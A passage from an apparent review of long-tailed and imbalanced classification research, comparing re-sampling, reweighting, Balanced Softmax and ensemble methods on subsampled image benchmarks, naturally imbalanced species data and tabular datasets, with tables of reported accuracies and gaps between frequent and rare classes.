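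*Normalizing Batch Normalization for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2025) reported a different result. It re-ran the released code of several methods, including Balanced Softmax, under one common set-up on CIFAR, ImageNet-LT and iNaturalist, and every long-tail method beat plain cross-entropy. The two comparisons may both be right, because a common set-up does not ensure that plain training gets the settings that suit it best. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) also calls for strong baselines, but for judging more elaborate long-tail methods. It starts from a network already trained with Balanced Softmax and argues that researchers should credit any gain from retraining the last layer to that step, not to a more elaborate mechanism.

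The most thorough equal-tuning study on natural data is CLIMB. Liu and colleagues collected 73 naturally imbalanced tabular datasets and left out any whose imbalance was artificial. They compared 29 methods with a plain decision tree, trying 100 settings for each method that had any to tune. These are average scores on the datasets with a ratio below 5:

| Method | Area under the precision–recall curve | Balanced accuracy |
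| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain decision tree | 51.0 | 72.1 |
| Random under-sampling | 49.4 | 73.3 |
| Random over-sampling | 51.1 | 72.5 |
| Inverse-frequency weights | 51.2 | 72.4 |
| 100 trees on under-sampled subsets | 59.0 | 79.7 |

Re-sampling and weighting changed little here, and often made results worse at higher ratios. Under-sampling raised balanced accuracy but lowered the precision–recall score, which penalises false alarms more. Image benchmarks use balanced accuracy almost exclusively, so they tend to favour methods like under-sampling.

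Liu and colleagues conclude that ensembles are critical, but they do not compare against an ensemble of 100 trees without rebalancing. Averaging many trees usually beats a single tree whether or not the classes are balanced, so it is unclear how much of the gain has to do with imbalance. *Tabular Imbalanced Learning* (2026) also gives all methods equal tuning budgets, and studies how their ranking changes with sample size, number of features, imbalance and missing values.

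### Which findings hold on both kinds of data

More images per class help both on subsampled benchmarks and on naturally rare classes. Van Horn and Perona's network reached 33.2% accuracy on 1,000 species with 10 photographs each and 71.5% with 100 each. Correcting for class frequency also helps in both settings. Zhu and colleagues found that Balanced Softmax raised balanced accuracy by 6 points on ImageNet-LT, which is subsampled, and by 5 on iNaturalist, which is naturally imbalanced.

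The case for over-sampling is much weaker outside subsampled data. Buda and colleagues recommended it after their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it did not help on eBird. With 1,000 images per frequent species and 10 per rare one, switching from ordinary sampling to equal sampling of all classes lowered accuracy on the rare species from 34.2% to 32.1% in one dataset and from 38.6% to 33.5% in another.

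The largest difference is in how far rare classes fall behind. The iNaturalist figures for classifier retraining and for RIDE, which averages several experts, come from *Semantic-guided Fine-tuning of Foundation Model for Long-tailed Visual Recognition* (2025). The other figures come from the studies by Zhu, Kang and Chen and their colleagues.

| Training | Dataset | Frequent | Rare | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
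| Plain | ImageNet-LT | 66.0% | 8.8% | 57 points |
| Plain | iNaturalist 2018 | 75.3% | 60.0% | 15 points |
| Classifier retraining | ImageNet-LT | 61.8% | 27.4% | 34 points |
| Classifier retraining | iNaturalist 2018 | 69.0% | 63.2% | 6 points |
| RIDE | CIFAR-100-LT | 68.1% | 23.9% | 44 points |
| RIDE | iNaturalist 2018 | 70.9% | 73.1% | −2 points |

The networks differ between some rows, but not enough to explain the difference in gaps. One possible reason is that iNaturalist has nearly four times as many images as ImageNet-LT, all of living things, so features learned from common species may help with rare ones. Van Horn and Perona's result counts against this, since extra photographs of common birds did not help with rare ones. Another possible reason is that a rare species may look most like other rare species, which have no advantage in frequency, while a subsampled class's closest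 lookalike may have hundreds of times as many images.
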